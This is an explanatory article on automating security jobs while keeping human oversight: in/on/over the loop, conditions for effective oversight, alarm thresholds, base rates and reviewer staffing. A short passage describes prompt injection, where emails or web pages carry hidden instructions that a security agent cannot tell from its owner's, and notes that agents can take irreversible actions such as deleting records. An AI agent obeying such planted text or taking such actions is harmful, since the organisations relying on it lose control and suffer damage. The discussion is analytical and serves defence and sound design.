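# Automating Security Work While Keeping Its Decisions Visible and Open to Human Oversight

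## What changes when a machine takes over a security job

Security automation means any system that makes a security decision that a person used to make. The decision may be as small as whether a figure on a camera feed deserves a second look, or as large as whether a traveller may enter a country. Some of these systems use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. Others, such as a badge reader that refuses visitors' cards after six in the evening, apply rules that an engineer wrote in advance.

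Three jobs show the range of security work. A camera operator watches a bank of screens for trouble in a warehouse or station. A guard or border officer at a door or gate compares a person's face with a badge or passport and decides whether to let the person through. A security analyst, usually working in a room called a security operations centre, checks records of logins and file transfers on a computer network for signs of an intruder.

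In *From Guards to Guardians* (Security Management, 2025), Rachelle Loyear and Jeffrey Slotnick make the industry's case for using machines in all three jobs. They argue that machines respond faster than people and work to the same standard at any hour. A robot can patrol in extreme weather, or enter a building after an alarm, without putting anyone at risk. Software can also combine more material than any shift of people could read. Loyear and Slotnick imagine someone who loiters near a different loading dock each Friday afternoon, in a different uniform each time. No single patrol officer would see enough to notice the pattern, but it would appear in the pooled records. Loyear is a vice president at the guard company Allied Universal, and the article offers scenarios instead of measurements, so it is better evidence of buyers' hopes than of actual results.

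A guard at a door did more than detect, however. A visitor he turned away could see who had made the decision and ask him why. He could use his discretion to admit an employee who had forgotten her badge because he had known her for six years, or to stop someone using another person's valid badge. He could tell a manager or a court what had happened, including things nobody had told him to record. His name was on the rota, so there was someone to hold responsible. A buyer who compares guard and machine on detection alone overlooks all of this. A traveller in front of a gate that stays shut gets none of it unless the gate's operator provides substitutes, such as a staffed desk, a lasting record and a named manager.

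Losing some of the things on that list has benefits. Discretion also allowed the guard to stop people because he disliked the look of them, and many people would be glad to see less of that discretion. But other things on the list are hard to replace. In another of Loyear and Slotnick's scenarios, a system flags a person who approaches a side entrance and retreats several times at 3:42 a.m., in the rain. The detection is correct, but the analyst on duty has to work out what it means. After checking the video and the access logs and seeing no attempt to get in, the analyst concludes that the person probably wants shelter.

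Responsibility is the easiest thing to lose when a machine takes over a security job. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that once people give up control completely, it becomes unclear who should answer for a failure, and accountability stops working. Decisions can also become invisible to the people they affect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people may not know an automated system has judged them.

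### Four stages of a security task

"Automating the door" could mean automating different parts of the task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task like this into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage separately, to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic. The table shows one plausible arrangement for each job, with the machine's share growing from left to right.

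| Stage | Watching cameras | Monitoring a network | Controlling a border gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Machine: cameras record the site | Machine: software collects login records | Machine: the gate reads the passport and photographs the face |
| Analysing | Machine: software flags a person lingering at a side door | Machine: software scores a login as unusual | Machine: software compares the two faces |
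| Choosing | Person: the operator decides whether it matters | Machine: software selects a response, such as cutting off a laptop | Machine: a match means "admit" |
| Acting | Person: the operator sends a guard | Person: the analyst cuts the laptop off, or declines to | Machine: the gate opens |

Other arrangements are common. Some network tools cut the laptop off by themselves, and some gates only advise an officer.

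Parasuraman and colleagues evaluate a design first by its effect on human performance, and second by its reliability and the consequences of wrong actions. They put human performance first because automation changes what people do and can give them new work coordinating with the machine, rather than simply removing work. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with Kaber that models like Parasuraman's may describe such operators poorly and that their predictions often fail to match what observers see. The model's four stages are probably safer to use as a checklist of who does what than as a forecast of what will happen in a control room.

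When a machine takes over a security job, the person's work becomes mostly watching the machine. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) describes experts moving from doing a task to overseeing a system that does it, a role that can become monotonous and remote from their skills. In its workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had twenty minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which allowed under fifteen seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops tested grading rather than security work, but an operator with a long queue of alerts has similarly little time for each one.

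### In, on and over the loop

Descriptions of automated systems usually place the person "in", "on" or "over" the loop. The term comes from control engineering, where a sensor sends readings to a controller, the controller acts, and the sensor measures the result. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that most decision systems have no such loop, because the outcome does not routinely feed back to the source of the information. For example, when a border gate wrongly refuses a traveller, the refusal does not itself correct the matching software.

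Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by how she affects the system's decisions. She is in the loop if the system can't produce a decision without her, and on the loop if it produces decisions by default but she can stop or change them. If software unlocks a door only once a guard approves, the guard is in the loop. If it unlocks the door in ten seconds unless the guard objects, the guard is on the loop, even if the guard's screen looks almost identical in both cases.

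"Over the loop" is used the most loosely of the three terms. In the sense most useful for security work, a person over the loop sets the system's limits and reviews its results as a whole, without following individual decisions. Baum and Laux describe a similar arrangement, in which a person sets limits before the system runs and revises them based on the results. They call this anticipatory and class it as a form of being on the loop. Their example is a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to intervene, though a person can still adjust its sensitivity. Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, used "human-over-the-loop" in its 2020 governance framework for a supervisory role that other writers might well call "on the loop".

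A practical test is what happens when the person overseeing the door goes to lunch. If the door stays locked, she was in the loop. If it keeps opening and nobody can stop it until she returns, she was on the loop. If her absence makes no difference until the next review of the settings, she was over the loop.

Keeping a person in the loop is often not the safest arrangement. In 2017 Durham police in England began using a tool called HART, which rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS treats this as automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. Baum and Laux conclude that someone who approves everything without judgement provides no oversight, and that a well-prepared person on the loop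 may give better protection.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that proper oversight uses up the same time, attention and expertise that automation was supposed to free, so an organisation gets the promised savings only to the extent that it relaxes oversight. The argument is about general-purpose AI and seems strongest there. When camera software flags a figure at a door, the operator can check by looking, but when a system reads a week of network records and writes up its conclusions, the analyst must either repeat the work or take it on trust. One answer is to match oversight to risk. The EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention, asks for formal, fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. This limits the problem to high-risk decisions, where oversight still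 takes up the time that automation was meant to free.

### What an overseer needs

Human oversight is a person's ability to notice, understand and change what an automated system does, soon enough to make a difference. One form of it is human review, in which a person checks an individual machine decision before or after it takes effect. Baum and Laux use "oversight" more strictly, only for people on the loop. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions. The EDPS has collected real failures corresponding to each condition. They come more from welfare offices, courts and roads than from guard posts, but any of them could happen at a guard post.

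The person overseeing an automated system needs the power to intervene. She lacks that power if the stop button doesn't work or her boss forbids her to press it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

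She also needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what her own intervention would cause. In the Basque Country, police officers and judges use a scale called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. Many reportedly lacked the training to interpret its scores and in some cases followed them uncritically.

Self-control, the third condition, means that the overseer can stay focused on the task and carry out her decisions. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators also faulted Uber, whose system did too little to detect or prevent such distraction. Sterz and colleagues similarly argue that oversight will fail in any monitoring job, no matter who does it, if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.

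Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning that she has to want to reduce the risk. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were responsible for checking the notices and could stop them. But management set targets that rewarded volume, and many employees passed the notices on without proper review. A control room that ranks its operators by how quickly they clear alerts gives them the same incentive.

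According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for the outcome if and only if he meets the first three conditions. So a guard with no working override cannot replace the person who used to stand at the door and answer for the outcome, even if he is still on the rota. Blaming him shields whoever designed or bought the system.

### How detection goes wrong

Most detection software produces a score that measures, for example, how closely two faces resemble each other or how unusual a login looks. If the score is above a threshold, the system raises an alert or declares a match. Someone has to choose the threshold, which is a typical task for the person over the loop.

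A false positive is an alarm without a threat, or an incorrect match, such as when the software flags an employee working late as an intruder. A false negative is a threat or match that the system misses, such as when an intruder logs in with a stolen password and the software scores the login as normal. For a given system, raising the threshold generally produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

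A face recognition match can help or harm the person in front of the camera, so a low false positive rate is easy to misread without knowing what a match means. At a border gate that compares travellers with their passport photos, a false positive lets an impostor through, and a false negative delays the passport's rightful owner. When a camera compares passers-by with a list of wanted people, a false positive stops an innocent person, and a false negative lets a wanted person walk on. A stricter threshold, which requires a closer resemblance for a match, therefore delays more honest travellers at the gate but stops fewer innocent passers-by.

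False positives are also easier for an overseer to find than false negatives, because they appear as alerts she can investigate. A false negative produces no alert, so an operator who sees only alerts will miss it. Some mistakes become visible only across many cases. Gaube, Langer and colleagues, in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), give a hospital example in which a radiologist corrects a single wrong report, a safety officer looks for trends across many reports, and a committee restricts the system to certain groups of patients. A security department could divide the work in the same way, with the operator handling individual alerts and someone else looking for patterns, such as a door that repeatedly refuses the same people.

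The base rate is the proportion of real threats among everything the system examines. On most days, almost every login and almost everyone who walks past a camera is harmless. Even an accurate detector can then produce mostly false alarms, because the small fraction of harmless events it wrongly flags can outnumber the real threats it catches.

### Two meanings of "transparent"

In computing, "transparent" often describes something that users do not notice. A transparent proxy, for example, relays a computer's web traffic without the user having set anything up. In writing on oversight, the word means nearly the opposite: operators, affected people or auditors can inspect a system's decisions, reasons and errors. A face recognition entrance may be transparent in the first sense, because staff can walk in without stopping, but not in the second, because an employee whom it refuses cannot find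 out why. Only the second sense bears on accountability, and a buyer has to specify that kind of transparency, along with who will do the inspecting. The EDPS asks for an explanation clear enough that the people affected can understand, review and challenge the decision.

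## Deciding whether to automate a security task, and how far

Lorrie Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), advises designers to keep people out of security decisions wherever possible, because people so often fail at them. Edwards, Poole and Stoll, in *Security Automation Considered Harmful?* (2007), argue that automating those decisions has limits that would remain even if the technology were faultless. They all accept that some tasks need people and others need machines. They disagree mainly about whether designers should have to justify keeping a person, as Cranor holds, or removing one, as Edwards and colleagues hold.

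### The case for automating

Some security work is too large for people to do. An intrusion prevention system inspects every packet (a small unit of data sent across a network), at a rate no administrator could match. Edwards and colleagues count this among the tasks worth automating, along with blocking attacks that experts have already identified. Once someone has worked out what a piece of malicious code looks like, there is no benefit in having people judge it again on each computer it reaches.

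Cranor recalls that early antivirus programs asked users to decide what to do about every virus detected, whereas later ones repaired or isolated the infected file without asking. This removed a decision that users had no good basis for making.

Software updates provide some of the clearest numbers on automation. Many updates repair flaws that attackers already know about, so an owner who puts one off stays exposed. *Out of the Loop* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2014) cites a count that other researchers made after Microsoft began installing updates automatically by default. Of the computers running the older release of Windows XP, 5% were fully up to date, compared with 90% of those running the release with the new default. Some of that gap may exist because people who had moved to the newer release were already more likely to install updates.

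Wash and colleagues compared what 37 graduate students without formal computer training believed about their Windows laptops with the records on those machines. Twenty-eight misunderstood what their computer was doing, and over half could not get it to do what they intended. Yet many of the laptops were safer than their owners meant them to be. Clearer settings might have made some of them less safe by helping their owners postpone updates. Anyone who argues for human oversight has to take into account that people who understand and can control a system do not always make it safer.

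The case for automation extends to guard posts. Robots can take over the dangerous ones, and automation can also reduce mistakes and abuse by guards. A guard in the tenth hour of a night shift misses things he would have caught in the second. Some guards wave their friends through, search the same kind of young man every time, or abuse the people they search. An automated gate can't do favours for friends or grab anyone, and a traveller who remembers a humiliating search may well prefer it. Software can still treat groups unequally if its designers trained it on poor examples, and it will then do so at every door where it runs. But an auditor can run the same test on it a thousand times, which nobody can do with a guard.

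### Limits that better technology does not remove

Edwards and colleagues define security automation as taking a decision away from the user, and they arrange automated systems by how rigid their rules are.

- With a *fixed policy*, the designer writes the rule into the system itself. A private network that admits anyone with the right digital key works this way, and so does a lock that opens to any valid badge.
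- With a *customizable policy*, somebody sets the rules and the system enforces them until somebody changes them. Company firewalls, which control what traffic may enter or leave a network, are an example. So is a door schedule that a facilities manager typed in three years ago and has since forgotten.
- With a *dynamic policy*, the system keeps adjusting its own rules. A spam filter learns from the messages its owner marks as junk, and a door system might learn each employee's usual hours and refuse an entry that looks odd.

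A buyer who finds the fixed rule too crude may want the dynamic one, which fits more situations but which the people subject to it can't easily predict. When it makes a wrong decision, they have little idea why. In 2007 hardly anyone had tested dynamic security systems on users. Edwards and colleagues left open whether finer rules would solve the problem or just produce more borderline cases.

They trace the trouble to three sources, beginning with context. Many security decisions depend on circumstances that nobody can list in advance. One research team built a collaborative writing tool that gave each author a role with set permissions, but the roles changed so often that maintaining them took more effort than the controls were worth. In another study, employees sometimes left emails unencrypted because they were afraid of looking paranoid to their colleagues, a concern that designers of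 encryption software are unlikely to have accounted for. People tend to work around rules that don't fit their situation, for example by propping a door open with a fire extinguisher.

Automated rules also reflect the values of whoever set them. Canada's second-largest telecommunications company once blocked its subscribers from reaching the website of the telecommunications workers' union. A better filter would not have helped those subscribers, because the filter did what the company wanted. Most conflicts are milder, as when an administrator who has to clean up after break-ins wants strict controls that an employee with a deadline finds maddening.

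Rare failures are the third source, and they do more harm than their number suggests. When a system can't settle a case, it can either ask someone or carry on. Firewalls used to ask the user to allow or deny a connection, in messages that named a program and a numerical address. Most people couldn't answer sensibly, so they learned to click whatever made the message disappear. Carrying on avoids the interruption, but the system may be unable to detect its own mistake. Edwards and colleagues point out that if a spam filter permanently deletes messages, many people would switch it off the first time it destroyed an important one, however rarely that happened. A filter that moves the same message to a junk folder makes the same error but does far less harm.

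All of this concerned end users, who use a computer to do something else and experience security as an interruption. The complaint about interruptions applies much less to guards and analysts, because security is their job, their employer can train them, and handling alerts is what they are there to do. The point about context applies to them just as fully. No rule anticipates a case like Loyear and Slotnick's figure at the side door, who probably wanted shelter from the rain.

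The point about values is stronger at an office entrance than at home. A home user who hands a decision to software lives with the result, and can usually uninstall the program if she dislikes it. At an office entrance, the guard loses the decision, while the visitor lives with the result and can't remove the system. The manager who chose the system may not be affected. A buyer who consults only the guards therefore won't hear from the people most exposed to the system's mistakes.

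### Why success makes failures harder to handle

Software that handles nearly every security decision gives its users no practice at making one. When it can't classify a program, it prompts them to decide whether the program is spyware. Edwards and colleagues argue that the more successfully the software has spared users such decisions, the worse they will be at making those it leaves to them.

The idea goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who was writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. A designer who considers the human operator unreliable automates every task he can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and he may have given little thought to helping her do them. The designer also makes mistakes, which can become a major source of trouble in the running plant.

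The operator of an automated process has two jobs left: monitoring for problems and taking over when one occurs. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. A skilled operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like the inexperienced one. The operator also lacks a sense of what has been happening. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have time to do this, and the process is probably behaving abnormally because something set off the alarm.

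Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happened. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Bainbridge calls checking the computer's decisions an "impossible task". The owner installed the computer because it decides better or faster than she does, so she cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

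She suggests that the most successful systems may therefore need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. So a business case for replacing six guards with a gate and one supervisor should include the cost of keeping that supervisor capable. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) raises the same worry about security analysts, who learn the trade through entry-level work that is now a candidate for automation.

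Bainbridge still supports automatic action in some cases, depending on how much time there is and what a shutdown costs. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever the expense. If nobody can build such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Manual shutdown suits processes that can wait several minutes while someone works out what is happening. The same reasoning applies to many security tasks. Malicious software can spread between computers before an analyst has opened the alert, so isolating an infected laptop is a good candidate for automation, particularly because someone can reconnect it an hour later. A suspicious pattern of visits to a loading dock over several weeks can wait for a person to review it.

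### Six questions to ask before buying

Edwards and colleagues condense their argument into six questions for designers. A buyer can work through them one by one, but it makes sense to start with the fourth, because a good answer to it can make the others unnecessary.

1. **Is there an alternative at least as good?** The best alternative is to change the task so that nobody has to make the decision. A company that moves its meeting rooms to the public side of the lobby no longer has to decide which visitors to let through the inner door. A shop that banks its takings every evening has no cash to guard overnight. Edwards and colleagues also describe "implicit security", in which the system infers permission from something a person does anyway. When an employee invites a client to a meeting, for instance, the invitation could itself activate a visitor's badge for that hour. If the decision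 has to stay, the buyer can still give the person who makes it better information and leave it in her hands.

2. **How accurate is the system?** Perfect accuracy would justify automation if the system could also cope with unusual circumstances, but few systems offer either. Short of that, the benefit has to exceed the risk of failure, and people have to be able to spot mistakes and correct them. A vendor's accuracy figure from a quiet laboratory says little about a station at rush hour, so a buyer should ask for results from a site like her own.

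3. **Whose values does it embody, and where will people use it?** The buyer should list who sets the rules, who operates the system and who is subject to it, and then talk to all of them. Night cleaners and wheelchair users may know things about a door that the facilities manager does not.

4. **Does it reduce the load on people?** A system can simplify one decision and create several others. If a guard used to make fifty judgements a shift and now has to clear three hundred alerts, the machine has added to her work.

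5. **Can people tell what it is doing?** They need status indicators that they understand, and Edwards and colleagues would go further and show them some of the machinery that designers usually hide. The difficulty is to do this without an interface so complicated that people ignore it or turn it off.

6. **What happens when it fails?** Some person will end up with the decision, and she needs the means to make it. Bainbridge adds that an automatic system should fail obviously, because one that compensates quietly for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can control it. A buyer can test this by asking the vendor to break the system during the demonstration.

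Almost no system passes the accuracy question outright, so most decisions depend on comparing benefits with risks. The procedure does not produce a score or include a method for that comparison, so two careful buyers could answer all six questions the same way and still disagree.

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) calculates a suitable degree of autonomy from a task's complexity, its risk and the trust that the system deserves, each scored from 0 to 1. The result is one of five levels, from fully manual work at level 0 to almost unsupervised operation at level 4. At level 2 the software proposes a response to a serious threat and waits for approval. At level 3 it carries out defined tasks alone and involves an analyst only in exceptional cases. The framework labels level 3 "human-in-the-loop", but by Baum and Laux's test the analyst is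 on the loop, because the system acts without her. The levels would be useful in a contract, where "automated" is otherwise ambiguous. But they don't settle the buyers' disagreement about risk, because someone still has to decide whether a task's risk is 0.4 or 0.7.

### Replacing responders or supporting them

An organization that decides against fully automating a task can still use software to help the people who do it. In *Security Orchestration and Incident Response* (2017), Bruce Schneier distinguished tools that replace the people who respond to an attack from tools that make those people more effective. He called the second approach orchestration. His rule was that "you can only automate what you're certain about". Antivirus software, firewalls, software patching and login systems met that standard because they were right almost all the time and the industry had ways to handle their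 errors. Incident response, the work of finding out what an intruder has done and getting him out, did not, because the intruder adapts to whatever the defenders do. Schneier's own company sold tools for human responders, so he had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the distinction is still useful.

Current products fall on both sides of his line. The design software company Figma has built AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out many steps using other software. According to InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* (2026), these agents investigate alerts, search past incidents and prepare fixes, and help Figma's engineers resolve complex alerts about 70% faster. Blackpoint Cyber's agent, described in SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026), contains threats to user accounts by itself, but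 only those it identifies with high confidence, a restriction close to Schneier's rule.

Florian Matusek, who works for the security software company Genetec, draws a similar line for physical security in *Responsible AI in Security* (2026). He favours tools that let an operator search hours of footage by describing what she is looking for, but he would leave her to decide whether to call the police, order an evacuation or grant access in an emergency. His rule on emergency access is too broad. In many buildings a fire alarm unlocks the doors automatically, and few people inside would want to wait for an operator to decide.

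Schneier expected machines to take over real-time incident response eventually, perhaps within his readers' children's lifetimes. He guessed that they would do it by learning to operate under uncertainty, because no amount of data would remove that uncertainty. Agents that attempt this arrived within a decade. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 AI models the disk contents of ten computers compromised in staged attacks, along with alerts from a security product. Each model had to work out what had happened and plan the repairs. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4%, and no model found and planned a fix for every problem on even one computer. All the models were better at finding problems than at planning repairs, often proposing the obvious first fix and leaving out the rest. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores will already understate what agents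 can do.

The speed of attacks puts pressure on defenders to let agents act alone. At the Black Hat security conference in 2026, Michael Dalton of OpenAI argued that defenders will have to automate the whole sequence of finding a flaw, writing a patch, installing it and reversing it if something breaks. Automating only the search, he said, would leave engineers with more flaws than they had time to fix. Stratechery's *Autonomy and Innovation* (2026), which quotes him, explains that companies still hesitate because a failed patch may break a working product, whereas an attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails.

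Speed also creates a risk. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2025) observes that agents have to read material that attackers can write. An email or web page may contain hidden instructions, and a language model cannot reliably tell them from its owner's. An attacker who plants such instructions benefits when the agent is fast, because nobody has time to check what it has read. The essay concludes that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three.

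Requiring a person to approve each step again is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to agents and describes "approval fatigue", in which users who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. If certainty is no longer available and constant approval doesn't work, the decision to automate should probably depend on whether someone can undo the action. Dalton's sequence can automatically reverse a bad patch. But an agent that deletes records or shuts down a hospital's network can cause harm that nobody can undo, and *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists safe limits on irreversible actions as an unsolved problem.

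### An office door and a school weapons detector

Two invented cases show how the six questions can lead to different answers. In the first, a company with 300 employees wants a badge lock to replace a receptionist who admits people by sight. In the second, a school wants a walk-through detector to replace a guard who glances into bags as 1,200 pupils arrive within half an hour.

| Question | Office door | School weapons detector |
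|---|---|---|
| Is there an alternative? | Partly: meeting rooms outside the locked area would spare most visitors the door | Partly: if laptops stay at school, they can't set off the alarm |
| How accurate is it? | Recognises a valid badge almost every time, but not who is holding it | Flags some harmless metal objects and misses some weapons |
| Whose values, and in what setting? | The employer's; staff can complain to a manager | The school's; pupils must attend and have little say |
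| Does it reduce the load? | Yes: someone has to deal only with visitors and lost badges | Only if staff can check the alarms without holding up the queue |
| Can people tell what it is doing? | A light shows whether the badge worked | A screen shows where on the pupil or bag the alarm arose |
| What happens when it fails? | An employee waits outside and rings the bell | A pupil undergoes a needless search, or a weapon gets in |

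The company can let the lock admit badge holders without human review, as long as someone answers the bell. The school should automate only detection and leave an adult to decide what an alarm means and how to respond.

The difference comes more from what each system has to establish than from the quality of its sensors. The company decides who may enter, so any badge on its list is authorised. The lock can be wrong about who is holding the badge, but not about whether the badge is authorised. No list can settle whether a pupil is carrying a knife. The detector has only indirect evidence, such as the shape and density of a piece of metal, and a ring binder may produce similar evidence. An adult can settle the matter by opening the bag.

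The failures also differ in how easily people can notice and correct them. An employee whom the lock wrongly refuses knows at once and rings the bell, and a colleague can let them in within a minute. Nobody can undo a search that has embarrassed a fourteen-year-old in front of her friends, and if the detector misses a knife, nobody at the entrance finds out.

A school that keeps an adult in charge of the response may still do better with the detector than with the guard who glanced into bags. The guard may have missed more weapons, and he chose whose bags to open, perhaps by race or reputation. A detector that screens every pupil removes that choice, which may be the best argument for buying it. Some discretion returns after an alarm, when an adult decides whether to take a quick look in the pupil's bag or send the pupil to the office, so the school would need a rule for that decision too.

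Both answers depend on where the equipment is used. If the company fitted the same badge lock to a pharmacy's drug storeroom, entry by a thief with a stolen badge would be the most serious failure, and the pharmacy would want a second check of the badge holder's identity.

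## Setting the alarm threshold and counting the alerts people must review

A school that buys a weapons detector has to decide how easily the alarm should go off and how many adults it needs to check the alerts. Both decisions depend on how many of the alerts will be real, which the school can't work out from the vendor's accuracy figure alone.

### How many alerts are real

The share of alerts that are real depends on the base rate, *p*, and on two properties of the system. The detection rate, *s*, is the proportion of real threats that set off an alert, and the false positive rate, *f*, is the proportion of harmless events that set one off.

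Suppose the system examines *N* events. Of these, *pN* are threats, and the system catches *psN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* events are harmless, and they produce (1 − *p*)*fN* false alarms. Dividing the real alerts by all the alerts cancels *N* and leaves:

share of alerts that are real = *p·s* / (*p·s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

Suppose a large company's software checks every login for signs of an intruder, and one login in a million is malicious. The software catches 95% of malicious logins and wrongly flags only one harmless login in 100,000. Out of 100 million logins, it would catch 95 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 9% of its alerts would be real.

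A better detection rate hardly helps. Even if the software caught every malicious login, only 9% of its alerts would be genuine. If it instead made a tenth as many false alarms, the share would rise to 49%. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies this argument to network security and concludes that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

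The base rate matters just as much. If one login in a thousand were malicious, 99% of the same software's alerts would be real. A vendor can therefore report accurate results from a test full of staged attacks, and nine-tenths of the alerts the buyer has to review can still be false alarms.

The false positive rate is the easiest of the three quantities to measure. A buyer can run the system for a few weeks and have someone check its alerts without acting on them, since nearly everything it screens will be harmless. To measure the detection rate, she needs known threats, such as a colleague carrying a replica gun past the cameras. She usually has to guess the base rate, but a guess within a factor of ten is often enough to determine whether most alerts will be false.

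### Moving the threshold

The detection rate and the false positive rate both depend on the threshold. The invented figures below illustrate how the login software might behave at three thresholds for 100 million logins, 100 of which are malicious.

| Threshold | Intruders caught | Intruders missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |
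| Medium | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 9% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |

Alerts are most trustworthy at the high setting, but it misses almost a third of the intruders. Moving from high to medium catches 25 more intruders but adds 900 false alarms, or 36 for each additional intruder caught. Moving from medium to low catches only four more and adds 9,000 false alarms, or 2,250 for each.

Whether 2,250 is too many depends on what a mistake costs. An alert is worth checking if the chance that it is real, multiplied by the cost of missing a real one, is greater than the cost of the check. If a check costs $5 and a missed intruder costs $100,000, any alert with more than a one in 20,000 chance of being real is worth checking. Even the low setting easily meets that standard, and a queue can be worth reviewing when 99% of its alerts are false.

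The calculation, though, leaves out any decline in the reviewer's alertness between the first false alarm and the two-thousandth. It also counts only the employer's money. A false alarm about a login may take an analyst a few minutes to review, but a false alarm at a school entrance can lead an adult to search a child, and most of that burden falls on the child.

British police forces have argued over such a threshold. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for a face-search system to reduce bias in its results. The share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed the order the following month. The percentages don't measure how many of the lost leads were useful,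 and without that number neither side could show that its threshold was better.

### How many reviewers it takes

The number of people a system needs follows from its alerts:

reviewers on duty = alerts per hour × minutes per review ÷ usable minutes per reviewer per hour

Usable minutes are what remains of an hour after breaks, handovers and writing up notes, and 45 is a reasonable starting assumption. Review time varies much more. At Kenwood High School in Maryland, where police later stopped a student who had been holding a bag of crisps, safety staff took about two minutes to review the images and cancel the alert, according to the school system's timeline as reported by The Baltimore Banner. A strange login takes longer because the analyst may have to look up the account's history or ring the employee.

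Suppose a login review takes six minutes, each analyst spends 45 minutes of every hour on reviews, and the 100 million logins arrive day and night over ten days. At the low threshold, the software raises 10,099 alerts in 240 hours, or about 42 an hour. The company then needs six analysts on duty, since 42 × 6 ÷ 45 = 5.6. At the medium threshold, the software raises fewer than five alerts an hour, so the company needs one analyst on duty.

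Those figures count only the people on duty at any one time. A week has 168 hours and a full-time analyst works about 40 of them, so each position takes 4.2 people, before allowing for holidays and illness. The low threshold therefore needs about 25 analysts, and the medium one needs four or five. Choosing the low threshold would mean hiring about twenty more people to catch four more intruders every ten days. A bank might consider that worth the salaries, but a furniture shop probably would not.

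The formula uses averages, but alerts tend to arrive in bunches. In the simplest queue model, which assumes one reviewer, random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by *u* / (1 − *u*), where *u* is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy. An alert waits about as long as one review takes if she is busy half the time, and nine times as long if she is busy 90% of the time. If a manager hires just enough reviewers to handle the average load, the queue will grow without limit. An alert that someone opens an hour late is little help against an attack that spreads within minutes.

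Reviewers who fall behind also tend to skim alerts or close any that look familiar. This has the same effect as raising the threshold, except that nobody chose the change or recorded it.

### Baltimore County's gun detector

An organisation can also put a quick check in front of a careful one. The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, do this with Omnilert, software that looks for objects resembling guns in images from ordinary security cameras. When the software's score passes a threshold, Omnilert's staff look at the image. They forward what seems serious to the school district, where safety staff decide whether to call the police.

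Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education examined the system in 2025, and *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) gives the office's main figures. The company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts the company forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. Newsweek used an AI assistant to produce the article, so a buyer who plans to rely on the 96% figure should check it in the inspector general's report.

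If both percentages describe the same stream of alerts, then of every 10,000 flags:

- the company's reviewers drop 9,600
- the school district receives 400
- fewer than 4 need the police.

The 1% in the inspector general's figures measures how often the district needed police, which depends on what the staff found as well as on what the software detected. Four students who are suing Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers over the Kenwood incident allege that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives, but the figures don't establish that. An alert that did not need police may still have been a correct detection. Some of these alerts involved replica weapons, and software that looks for gun shapes is working correctly when it flags a convincing toy. Others involved objects that deserved a closer look.

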